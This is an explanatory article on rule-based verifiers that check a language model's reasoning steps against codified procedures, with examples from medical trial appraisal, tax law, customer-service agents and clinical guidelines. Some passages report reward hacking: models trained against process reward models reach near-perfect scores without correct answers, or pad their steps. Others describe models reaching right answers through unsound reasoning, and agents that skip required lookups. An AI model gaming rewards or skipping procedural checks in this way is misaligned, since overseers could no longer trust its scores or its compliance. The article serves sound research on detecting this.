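# Rule-based process verifiers: checking a model's reasoning steps against codified procedures

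## What is a rule-based process verifier?

A rule-based process verifier is a program that checks a language model's written reasoning, step by step, against a predefined procedure, such as a clinical guideline, a tax statute or a checklist for appraising medical trials. It scores the reasoning with fixed rules that anyone can read, not with a learned model, so the same reasoning always gets the same score. Developers can use it to find faults in finished reasoning, or use its scores as a reward when they train the model.

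Language models solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before answering. At first, users got these steps by adding a phrase such as "let us think step by step" to the question; developers now also train models to produce them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) describes the resulting form as question, reasoning steps, answer. The steps make up the reasoning trace, which readers can inspect when an answer alone is of little use. However, the trace is itself model output and may not record how the model reached its answer.

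### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. For chat assistants, the reward usually came from a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method that replaces this network with a deterministic function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns a fixed positive reward if they match and zero otherwise.

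*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the output in the required format. Neither depends on the quality of the reasoning. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. It takes little compute, but it gives only one number for a trace that may run to thousands of words. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps.

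Which of the two a developer needs depends on what the trace is for. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates errors in the final answer from errors in the trace. It concludes that outcome feedback is the more efficient choice when only the answer matters, but that getting sound steps requires process feedback or something close to it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that models often reach right answers without sound steps.

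Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught language models to pick chess moves. The models first learned to write their analysis in a fixed layout, with an estimated win rate for each candidate move, and then trained on an outcome reward for picking the right move. The share of positions in which one model, Qwen3-8B, found the best move rose from 21% to 53%. But its analysis got worse over the same training. It recommended the move it had given the highest win rate in 96% of positions before training and 72% after, and its win rate estimates became less accurate.

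In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with outcome rewards alone. They cut its reasoning traces short at various points to see whether the answer changed, and they asked a second model to work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question. During training, the answer came to depend less on the trace on 19 tasks, and the second model became less able to work out the answer from the trace on 17. But both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, so outcome rewards can produce useful reasoning when a task demands it. The model could learn many of the other tasks about as well without a trace.

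### Learned judges

A process reward needs someone or something to grade a model's reasoning steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that the model's output is fully readable but doesn't come with labels marking each step as correct or incorrect, and that adding them may take a human expert or a formal proof checker.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to read solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and mark every step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were ambiguous, for example because they were technically valid but misleading. The labellers produced 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. This made it a process reward model, a network that takes a solution and returns the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied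 these probabilities to score the whole solution. When they generated many solutions per problem and kept the one with the best score, they got 78% of a 500-problem test set right, well ahead of the result with a network trained on final answers alone. They argued that one reason was that grading by final answer gives full credit to solutions that reach the right number through wrong reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues used their network only to rank finished solutions, not to train the solver. Training is a much harsher test of the network. Ranking only selects among existing solutions, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the solver in whatever direction raises the score. When the score rises without the solver getting better at the problem, researchers call it reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models against published process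 reward models and saw near-perfect rewards but almost no correct answers. In *ScalePRM*'s experiments (2025), models raised their scores by padding solutions with extra steps or by combining everything into one step. The DeepSeek-R1 developers had already declined to use neural reward models to score answers or steps in reasoning tasks, because they had seen such hacking in large training runs.

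The other complaint about learned judges is that they are opaque. A process reward model, or a general model prompted to grade steps, returns a score that nobody can trace to a rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that verifiable rewards had removed gameability and opacity from the grading of answers, and that a learned step judge brings both back in the grading of steps.

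Researchers are therefore interested in programs, which give the same verdict on the same trace every time, need very little compute, and follow rules that a domain expert can read and dispute. Kim and colleagues could grade the chess analyses with pattern matching, rule lookups and queries to a chess engine, without a judging model at training time. But a program with a mistaken rule repeats the mistake on every trace. A program can also grade steps only where somebody has specified what a correct step looks like, as in chess, arithmetic and, to a degree, fields that write down how a decision must be reached.

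### The running example: bias from the randomisation process

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) takes one of these procedures from medicine. In a systematic review, reviewers gather all the trials that bear on a medical question, judge each one for flaws that could have distorted its result, and then weigh the trials together. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the current tool of the review organisation Cochrane, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. "Risk of bias" is therefore a judgement about how a trial was run, and a trial at high risk may still have the right result.

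The way patients are assigned to the treatment or comparison group can introduce bias. If chance alone decides, the two groups have the same prognosis on average, even where it depends on factors nobody has measured. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes how a doctor who can foresee the next assignment may undermine this by turning a patient away or delaying the patient's entry until the preferred treatment comes up.

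A trial described as "randomised" may not have assigned patients at random. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Cochrane's detailed guidance by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), quotes one trial that "randomized" patients by the first letter of their doctor's surname. It also describes a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, in which patients admitted on odd dates got the new drug and those admitted on even dates got the usual treatment. The drug group ended up with 589 patients and the other with 442. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand times, so doctors probably steered patients towards the odd dates. Such failures usually have a modest effect on results. Trials with an inadequate or unclear randomisation method exaggerate treatment effects by about 7% on average.

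Pronesti, Belz and Hou break the judgement into four questions, and the model must answer each with one of two permitted step labels:

1. Does the paper report how the randomisation was done? (*reported* or *not reported*)
2. Was the method random? (*random* or *non-random*)
3. Could anyone predict the sequence of assignments? (*unpredictable* or *predictable*)
4. Did the groups differ at baseline, before treatment, in a way that suggests a problem? (*likely* or *none*)

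The model then gives a final answer of low, moderate or high risk. A decision rule, meaning a fixed mapping from step labels to a conclusion, determines what that answer ought to be. The program goes through the labels in order and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the randomisation is *not reported*, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method is *non-random*, the risk is high.
3. If the sequence is *predictable*, the risk is moderate.
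4. If a baseline imbalance is *likely*, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise the risk is low.

Pronesti and colleagues use a 2015 trial of stem cell transplantation for Crohn disease as their worked example. According to the annotation, a computer generated the sequence, sealed envelopes concealed it, and the groups looked alike. The trial's labels are therefore *reported*, *random*, *unpredictable* and *none*, and the rule returns low. The 1948 trial would get *reported*, *non-random*, *predictable* and *likely*, and the rule would return high at its second line.

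This rule is simpler than Cochrane's and does not always match it. If investigators used a non-random sequence but concealed it properly, the guidance by Higgins and colleagues gives "some concerns", the middle category, while the rule above returns "high". Cochrane's version also only proposes a judgement, which reviewers may override if they give reasons.

### What a correct answer leaves open

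Four questions with two labels each allow 16 combinations. The rule sorts them as follows.

| Randomisation | Method | Sequence | Baseline imbalance | Combinations | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not reported | either | either | either | 8 | moderate |
| reported | non-random | either | either | 4 | high |
| reported | random | predictable | either | 2 | moderate |
| reported | random | unpredictable | likely | 1 | high |
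| reported | random | unpredictable | none | 1 | low |

Ten combinations lead to moderate, five to high and one to low. Suppose a model reads the 1948 trial and writes *reported*, *random*, *unpredictable*, *likely*. The second and third labels are wrong because the model mistook assignment by calendar date for a random method and missed that doctors could predict the next assignment from the date. The rule still returns high, which is the correct answer, so an outcome reward gives full credit. A process reward would give credit only for the two correct labels.

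A model can reach "moderate" through incorrect steps even more easily. For example, if a paper reports only that patients were randomised, the correct first label is *not reported*. A model might instead invent a random number table and fixed-size blocks that recruiters could anticipate, choose the label *predictable*, and still reach "moderate". A model that chose every label by coin toss and then applied the rule correctly would reach "moderate" ten times in sixteen.

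Even a final answer of "low" doesn't establish which labels the model wrote, although it is the only answer that follows from a single combination of labels. An outcome reward doesn't require the model to apply the rule to its own labels, so a model can write *non-random* and conclude "low" two lines later. Pronesti and colleagues use "coherence" to mean agreement between the final answer and the answer implied by the model's own labels. The three large general-purpose models they prompted achieved it in only 36 to 51% of cases.

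### Form, rules and truth

When a verifier passes a trace, it may be certifying any of three properties, and a trace can have one without the others.

The weakest check is for form, which requires the trace to contain the four named steps in the right order, each ending in a permitted label. Simple pattern matching is enough to check this. The sequence *reported*, *random*, *unpredictable*, *none*, followed by "low", passes regardless of which trial the model was reading.

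A stronger property is that the trace follows the rules. To check this, the program feeds the model's labels into the decision rule and compares the result with the model's final answer. The sequence above also passes this check, but if applied to the 1948 trial, it would be wrong about nearly everything important despite being well formed and coherent.

The decision rule cannot check whether the steps are true of the case, because it has no access to the case. Somebody has to read the trial report and establish that the investigators went by the calendar. The verifier of Pronesti and colleagues instead compares each step label with a stored reference label, which it treats as correct. For training, the reference labels came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the human reviewers' final verdict and had to produce steps that justified it. Labels produced by a model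 instead of a human expert are called silver labels. The scoring program is therefore fixed, but part of what it compares against is a model's reading of the paper. A match shows that a label is true only if the reference is right. The program does not evaluate the written justifications that the model being checked gives for its labels.

The content of a claim is easier to check in chess because an engine can supply a strong estimate of the win rate in any position. Kim and colleagues could therefore use a program to check a claim's content as well as its layout and its consistency with the chosen move. No such engine exists for clinical trial reports.

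*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a verifier for logical reasoning in ordinary language. It separately checks each step's format, its meaning, and its use of the inference rule it names. It also keeps two stores of accepted conclusions. A conclusion enters the stricter store only if it passes all three checks. The rule check on later steps uses only that store and the original premises, so a true conclusion reached by misapplying a rule cannot support the next step.

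## Which parts of a reasoning step can a program check?

One step of a reasoning trace can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Suppose a model is assessing whether the 1948 anticoagulant trial assigned patients randomly. It writes that patients admitted on odd dates got the drug, that assignment by date is not random, and that the label is therefore *non-random*. There are six separate questions to ask about this step, and a program needs something different to answer each.

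| Layer | Question about the example | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Does the step end in a permitted label? | A text pattern |
| Order | Does this question come second in the procedure? | The list of steps |
| Evidence | Does the trial report contain the sentence about odd dates? | The text of the report |
| Category | Does assignment by date count as *non-random*? | A reference label or a judgement |
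| Rule | Does *non-random* lead to high risk? | The decision rule |
| Conclusion | Does the final answer match what all the labels imply? | The decision rule and all four labels |

Format is the easiest part of a reasoning step to check and the least informative. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes training models to write programs in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and an engine derives what follows from them. Training mainly rewards correct answers, with an optional extra reward for valid syntax. A program can have perfect syntax but only print a number without deriving it, so another extra reward discourages this.

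A program can check the order of steps and the application of rules exactly, because both checks work on a finite set of symbols and don't require interpreting sentences. The risk-of-bias rule, for example, has only 16 possible inputs. To check order, the program compares the position of each step with the positions of its prerequisites. If it gets either check wrong, the cause is a bug or a badly encoded rule, which someone can find and fix.

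If a model quotes its source word for word, a program can check the quote exactly with a text search. But models often paraphrase. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward for citing real statutes that allows for this. The checker extracts each cited statute's name, number and content. It then uses a neural network to turn the content, and every statute in a reference database, into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward is the share of citations that correspond to an actual provision. The network lets the checker accept loose wording, but the check then no longer relies on fixed rules alone. The reward can also count real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

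The category layer, where the model classifies a fact, is the difficult one to check. The decision rule starts from the label *non-random* but doesn't list the methods that label covers, such as assignment by admission date or surname, and investigators may invent others. A keyword search would not help much, because authors may call a method "randomized" when it is not. A checker can compare the model's label exactly with a reference label, but only for cases that somebody has already labelled. It can also ask a person or a model for a judgement, which works for new cases but is sometimes wrong. The remaining possibility is that the fact arrives already classified, for example as a database field with a few permitted values. A shop's order records usually come in that form, but tax cases rarely do.

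### Tax statutes as logic programs

Programmers have been translating statutes into Prolog since the 1980s, when one team encoded the British Nationality Act. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) does the same for simplified versions of nine sections of the US federal tax code. The dataset, SARA, also includes 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the task is to decide whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax somebody owes.

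The researchers translated the cases by hand as well. "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it started on that date. The facts use a vocabulary of 61 terms, mostly for things the statutes mention but don't define, such as marriage, residence and payment. With both the statutes and the cases in this form, the Prolog engine answers every case correctly.

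A worked example needs only two of the provisions. Under section 7703(a)(2), a person who is legally separated "under a decree of divorce or of separate maintenance" does not count as married. Section 1(c)(2), part of the rate schedule for unmarried people, covers taxable incomes above $22,100 and up to $53,500. It sets the tax at $3,315 plus 28% of the excess over $22,100.

Suppose a court granted Alice and Bob a decree of separate maintenance in 2016, and Alice, who has no children, had a taxable income of $40,000 in 2017. A model might reason as follows:

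1. Alice is legally separated under a decree, so she does not count as married.
2. The schedule for unmarried people applies, and $40,000 falls under section 1(c)(2).
3. The excess is $17,900, and 28% of it is $5,012. Adding $3,315 gives a tax of $8,327.

A program can confirm that both provisions exist, that the step determining Alice's marital status comes before the step choosing a schedule, that $40,000 lies in the stated range, and that the arithmetic is right. Even the category is easy to check here, because the case description uses the statute's words.

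Suppose instead that the couple never went to court and signed a private separation agreement. A private agreement is not a decree, so Alice still counts as married and the schedule for unmarried people does not apply. If the model records her as legally separated anyway, the engine again returns $8,327, and every inference in the derivation is valid. Holzenberger and colleagues list among their system's limits that somebody has to translate prose into facts, and that a small mistake in doing so can ruin the result.

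*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) measured how well language models do that translation. The test used the 100 cases whose answer is an amount, and counted an answer as right only if it matched to the dollar. The model answered directly in one setting, wrote a Prolog program with both the rules and the facts in another, and wrote only the facts in a third, where the engine used the hand-written statutes. A program that failed to run, or ran for more than ten seconds, counted as no answer. The table compares the results for GPT-5 with those for the fully hand-written version.

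| Rules written by | Facts written by | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| People | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| No program, direct answer | | 76 | 24 | 0 |

When people wrote the rules, all 14 misses came from GPT-5's encoding of the facts, since the engine solves the same cases when the facts are encoded correctly. The improvement from 53 to 86 is harder to attribute because, in the better setting, the model saw five similar cases with their correct translations as well as the statutes.

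Jurayj and colleagues also tried to catch bad translations without a reference label. GPT-4.1 answered each case directly and, separately, wrote the facts for the engine, and they accepted the answer only if both methods gave the same amount. This produced 47 right answers and no wrong ones, but left 53 cases unanswered. Agreement is weaker evidence than a reference label because the same model may misread a sentence the same way both times.

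Whether facts are the main source of error depends on the area of law. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write both rules and facts in Prolog for tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing cases. For cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, they compared the faulty programs with reference programs. For tax amounts, wrong facts caused 42 to 52% of the errors, depending on the prompt, and wrong rules caused 31 to 35%. For state housing law, 94 to 97% of the errors came from choosing or reading the wrong rule. For baggage fees, most errors were mistakes in calculation.

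These percentages depend on the reference programs, which were also written by a model and were kept if they ran and gave the known answer. But the contrast between tax and housing is large, plausibly because the tax cases all use the same nine sections. The housing questions draw on the statutes of many states, so much of the work is finding the provision that governs the question. A program can check whether a model took the right next step only if the procedure fixes what that step is. Where lawyers have to interpret statutes to determine the next step, the order layer needs a reference label, as the category layer does.

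### Preconditions on an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that look something up or change something. Companies often give agents a written operating procedure with preconditions, which are conditions that must be true before the agent may make a particular call. The agent's actions leave a log, so a checker can use that log as well as the model's own account of what it did.

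*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer service tasks, includes such a procedure for an online shop. The agent must first identify the customer. It may cancel an order only if the order's status is "pending", and it should look up the status before acting. It must list the details of the action and get an explicit yes from the customer, who must give one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake".

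Suppose an identified customer writes, "I found the same kettle for less, please cancel." The agent looks up the order, sees that it is pending, describes the cancellation and asks for confirmation. The customer says yes, and the agent calls the cancellation tool with the reason "no longer needed".

A program can check most of this from the log: that the tool and the order exist, that the reason is one of the two permitted values, that the status was "pending", and that the agent looked it up before cancelling. The status is a database field and needs no interpretation, but the agent has to interpret the customer's reason. A customer who has found a cheaper kettle no longer needs this one, in a sense, but the shop may have limited the reasons precisely to prevent such cancellations. The policy does not specify whether this reason qualifies, and the permitted value in the tool call only records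 how the agent interpreted it.

A program that sees only a cancellation call also can't check whether the customer consented, because the call looks the same whether the customer said "yes", said "let me think about it" or said nothing. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues formally that a checker that ignores the conversation will make unavoidable errors if identical calls require different decisions after different conversations. PolicyGuard's verifier is therefore a language model that reads the whole dialogue before any call that changes data.

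*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the checking between code and a judge model. Before each call that changes data, the code examines the call's arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. The judge model answers set questions whose answers depend on the conversation, and a Boolean rule combines those answers using *and*, *or* and *not*. The checker flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule. An answer counts as "no" only if the judge puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less, so doubtful cases go in the agent's favour.

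A verifier needs no judge model if every precondition in a procedure concerns something in a database. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has over 900 test cases of this kind in seven customer service domains. It includes each procedure both as prose for the agent and as code for the verifier. An earlier version of the paper, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of booking a driving test, which requires that the applicant is at least 16 *and* has passed the knowledge test. Some procedures instead join their conditions with *or*, and others require the agent to verify them in a fixed order.

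The verifier in AgentOrca makes three checks, and the agent must pass all of them:

- The preconditions of each action held when the agent took it.
- The database ended up as it would have if the coded procedure had run.
- The agent called the required lookup tools before acting, in an order that the procedure allows.

The last check catches lucky guesses, where an agent gets the right result without following the procedure, much as a model can reach a right answer through unsound steps. For example, an agent might book a test without looking up the applicant's age or test record. If the applicant happens to qualify, the preconditions hold and the database ends up correct.

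Some verifiers don't check whether an agent looked up information before acting. *ARE* (2025), a Meta paper on simulated environments for agents, compares the agent's data-changing actions with a list that human annotators prepared. It ignores lookups because an agent may gather the same information in several ways. This approach is reasonable when only the result matters, but it would miss a shop's agent that cancelled an order without checking its status.

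The ARE verifier is still useful as a test of how much exact checks add to a judge model. It requires exact matches for values such as the identifier of the email the agent is replying to, checks order and timing with fixed rules, and uses a judge model only to compare free text, such as the body of the email. On 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, the verifier agreed with the human label 98% of the time. The same judge model agreed 72% of the time when it was given all the actions and criteria at once. The judge alone was also too lenient, since only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with 99% for the combined verifier. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which is now an old model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

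Looser measures are also common. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) measures how well an agent followed the procedure by the share of expected actions it carried out. This gives partial credit, but a count of tool calls doesn't show whether the customer agreed to them. Barres and colleagues also allow conditions on the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but these are written in ordinary language, so checking them requires judgement. For their own telecom tasks, they test only the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection.

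A checker can also examine a plan before the agent acts. The checklist in *Prefix Executability* (2026) covers whether each tool exists and has the arguments it needs, whether each value is available when a step uses it, whether the plan meets stated preconditions, and whether earlier steps leave the data in a state that later steps can use. A plan to cancel an order and then change its address fails the last check. These checks find plans that cannot work, but they are little help in judging whether a workable plan is what the customer wanted.

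### Translating free reasoning into logic

The tax and shop examples depend on rules that somebody has already encoded. Another approach has a language model translate an ordinary reasoning trace into formal logic, so that a solver can test whether each step follows from what came before.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a trace one step at a time. A model translates each step into a formula, and the Z3 solver compares it with the formulas accepted so far. The checker accepts the step if it follows from them and reports a contradiction if it contradicts them. Otherwise, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The checker adds the premise if it is consistent with the rest and makes the step follow. If not, it reports the step as ungrounded. If the model cannot express a step in the available logic, the checker reports it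 as untranslatable.

Their example concerns a child, Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. Under the source document, children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The trace reads:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Charlie therefore qualifies in 2023.

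The model takes the premise for the first step from the question. For the second, it adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The third step follows from the document's rule, because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The fourth follows from the other three.

The third step passes even though it gives the wrong age limit, because entailment only requires that a statement follow from the rules, and a narrower version of a rule does. If a procedure requires the model to apply the actual threshold, a checker would also need to compare the thresholds.

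The paper's discussion of the example also shows how easy it is to misjudge what premises rule out. Feng and colleagues write that the checker would report a contradiction if the trace said "Charlie is at most 15". But the step would be ungrounded, because the stated premises only establish that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with being 15 or younger. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need the premise that somebody born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

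Feng and colleagues tested the method on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three datasets: ProofWriter (small artificial sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA. The last column gives the share of failed traces that had right answers, calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, passed | Right answers, failed |
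|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, where the source text is already close to formal logic, passing the check is a good sign that the answer is right. On the tax and biomedical questions, the verdict is a much weaker sign of whether the answer is right. The checker rejected about 85% of the tax traces, and nearly four in five of those had the right answer. Some of these rejections may be correct, since a trace can reach the right answer through an unsupported step. The figures cannot show how many, because they measure the accuracy of final answers, not of the verdicts on individual steps.

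This method is also less exact than it looks, because nearly every pass depends on premises that a model added. When the researchers stopped the model from supplying missing premises, only 0.6% of the tax traces passed. A judge model rated 93.5% of the premises taken from the tax documents as grounded in the text, and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that both the translation and the premises may be wrong, and that the solver can prove only that the formal version of the trace follows from the formal premises. In the tax example, if the translator turned "separation agreement" into "legally separated", the solver would not detect Alice's problem. Newer models should translate better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no solver can confirm that a formula means the same as an English sentence.

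### Which procedures are checkable?

Researchers who train agents often have no reliable way to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long attempt were responsible for its result. Zhang lists "weak intermediate verifiability" among the things that make this problem harder for agents, meaning that there is either no signal of whether a step was correct or only a proxy, such as a judge model's opinion. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 32 proposed methods that respond to this difficulty, more than for any of the other five in the audit. This count does not measure how often agents' steps are uncheckable.

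Steps are easier to check in procedures like the driving test booking, because the procedure defines what makes a step correct. At the time of the booking, a program can check whether the agent has looked up the applicant's age, however the conversation ends. This shows that the agent complied, but an agent can comply at every step and still make no progress. Credit assignment requires measuring how much the lookup contributed to the outcome, which this check does not do.

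Four questions help to decide whether a program can check a given procedure:

1. **Does it consist of discrete questions?** The risk-of-bias assessment has four. An instruction to "consider the overall quality of the trial" gives a program nothing to check separately.
2. **Does each question have a closed set of answers?** A cancellation reason with two permitted values does. A courteous explanation of a delay does not.
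3. **Do the answers determine what happens next?** They do in the driving test procedure. In state housing law, finding the rule that applies is often the hard part.
4. **Can the checker observe the facts?** An order's status is in the database. Whether a trial's patients were assigned at random is somewhere in the prose of a report, if the authors mentioned it at all.

Risk-of-bias assessment meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The same is true of the tax cases once somebody has encoded the statutes. For such procedures, a program can check that a trace is well formed and coherent, but it needs reference labels or a judge to check that the trace is correct about the case.

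Agent benchmarks often meet the fourth condition because their developers made the relevant facts observable. For *SOP-Bench* (2025), which has more than 2,000 tasks across 12 business domains, human experts wrote the operating procedures, AI generated matching tools and datasets, and people validated those. A hospital or warehouse that wanted the same checks would need records with a field for every fact its procedure depends on.

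## How is a written procedure turned into code, and how much is left out?

In the tax, shop and risk-of-bias examples, someone had already turned the procedure into rules. Because a verifier relies on those rules, it cannot check a recommendation that was never encoded, and it applies a badly translated rule as strictly as an accurate one. Coverage is the share of a procedure, or of the cases it applies to, that the encoded rules handle.

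Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, encoded thousands of medical recommendations. One comes from a guideline on kidney infections in children and concerns urine samples. In simplified form, doctors should collect a "clean catch", meaning urine that the child passes straight into a sterile container, but use a catheter if a reliable clean catch is unavailable. Turning this into code takes six steps:

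1. Extract the recommendation from the document, with the patients it covers, the action and any exceptions.
2. Name the variables and list their permitted values. Here "reliable clean catch available" can be *yes* or *no*.
3. Write the conditions, each of which is a test that comes out true or false. Other guidelines need numerical tests, such as "age is at least 65".
4. Build a decision tree, with a condition at each fork and an action at the end of each branch.
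5. Compile the tree into a function, a short piece of code that takes a patient's values and returns the action.
6. Test the function on sample patients and compare its output with the guideline.

Shen and colleagues write the result as *Y = f(X)*, where *X* is the list of patient values, *f* is the tree and *Y* is the recommended action. Running *f* on a patient's values also gives the path, or sequence of conditions, that led to the action. A verifier could compare a model's written reasoning with this path to check both the facts the model used and the action it recommended.

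### Encoding by hand

For decades, people did all six steps themselves. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules, which its developers worked out with specialists. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems were hard to extend and adapt because they relied on hand-written knowledge. Developers at the time found it harder to get experts' knowledge into a program than to write the program itself, a problem they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

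Researchers in medical informatics designed languages for turning written guidelines into code. Arden Syntax, which dates from around 1990, stores the logic for a single decision, such as whether to issue an alert about a dangerous laboratory result, in a self-contained module. Hospitals could share modules, but each had to rewrite the parts that fetched data from its own records. PROforma, from the 1990s, represents a guideline as a network of tasks, such as decisions, actions and requests for information, which suits treatment that continues for weeks. Both languages gave people a standard way to write down a guideline's logic, but someone still had to read the guideline and decide what it meant.

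### Encoding with a language model

Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for most of this reading. They started with an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, 607 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 234 from PubMed. They excluded non-American sources because recommendations vary between countries, and used a model to discard incomplete documents. When several documents matched in disease or drug, patient group and other metadata, they kept the newest. The table shows what happened to the recommendations next.

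| Stage | Number left | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 | |
| Judged actionable | 3,796 | 827 with no concrete condition and action, 127 near-duplicates |
| Valid decision trees | 2,800 | 996 |
| Working functions | 2,793 | 7 |

About 59% of the candidates became working functions. Only seven were lost when ordinary code compiled the trees, so programming was a negligible obstacle. The largest loss came when GPT-5.4 checked whether each tree was complete, had clear conditions, reached an output on every branch and used only variables the guideline supported. About a quarter of the trees failed this check, and the paper does not break the failures down by cause. The 827 candidates rejected earlier either recommended no concrete clinical action or did not fit the form "if this condition holds, do that". General advice to use clinical judgement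 would be one example.

The 59% is a share of the extracted candidates only, so coverage of the guidelines themselves must be lower. The extraction allowed at most four chunks of text per document and two recommendations per chunk, so a guideline with 40 recommendations could contribute no more than eight.

It is also unclear how many of the 2,793 functions are correct. GPT-5.4 extracted the recommendations, wrote the trees and then judged them. The final automated checks confirmed that each function ran and matched its tree, but not that the tree matched the guideline. The paper reports no human audit of the functions as a whole, and it uses "validated" to refer only to these automated checks.

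Shen and colleagues compared two individual rules with their sources. The rule for diagnosing diabetes was faithful, but the urine rule was not. Its function could return both a clean catch and a catheter, while the guideline calls for a catheter instead if a reliable clean catch is unavailable. The code had the exception in the wrong order. Two selected rules are not enough to estimate an error rate, but this mistake had passed every automated check. The researchers later reran the functions on all 9,991 training questions and reproduced every stored answer, but this test could not reveal the mistake because the stored answers came from the same functions.

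### Did running the rules make better training data?

Shen and colleagues used the functions to write an answer key. For each "factual" question, they sampled a patient's values, ran the function and stored the action it returned. They made sure the samples covered every condition in the tree and limited the share of cases that needed no action. This gave 4,963 questions.

Another 5,028 questions were counterfactual. Each gives the model the rule's recommendation for a patient but hides one of the patient's values. It then changes one of the visible values, and the model must infer the hidden value and give the new recommendation. The researchers kept only cases in which the change altered the output, although in 213 of them the function only repeated the same action a different number of times.

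For the counterfactual questions, the program also checks an intermediate step by comparing the inferred hidden value with the one originally sampled. This check is too strict. The hidden value was a yes or no in 4,623 questions, and in 1,123 of these, both answers fit the given information and led to the same new recommendation, but the program accepts only the sampled one. The final model was not trained with a reward based on this check, though it was trained on worked solutions that contained the sampled values.

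MedGuideX first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to imitate worked solutions to both kinds of question, which GPT-5.4 had written from the paths the functions took. It then applied reinforcement learning on the factual questions, with a reward of 1 for the right action, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. This is therefore an outcome reward, even though encoded rules supply the answers. Average accuracy on four medical benchmarks, covering exam questions and diagnosis, rose from 53.29% to 58.85%. Training on the raw text of the guidelines instead lowered it to 48.45%.

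This improvement could come from the questions themselves, regardless of how the answers are produced. To test this, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same questions with the same budget, but had GPT-5.4 read the guideline and write the answers and explanations directly. Both copies received the function attached to each question, so only the source of the answers and explanations differed.

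| Benchmark | Gain, answers written from guideline text | Gain, answers from executed code |
|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis from case reports) | 6.5 points | 8.7 points |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 5.6 points | 6.9 points |

Executed code gave better results on both benchmarks under all 15 training schedules the researchers tried. The differences were 2.2 points, or about 20 case reports, and 1.3 points, or about 17 exam questions. But at least three quarters of the overall gain came without executed code. Most of the benefit seems to come from having thousands of well-constructed questions about guidelines, and a smaller part from computing their answers with code.

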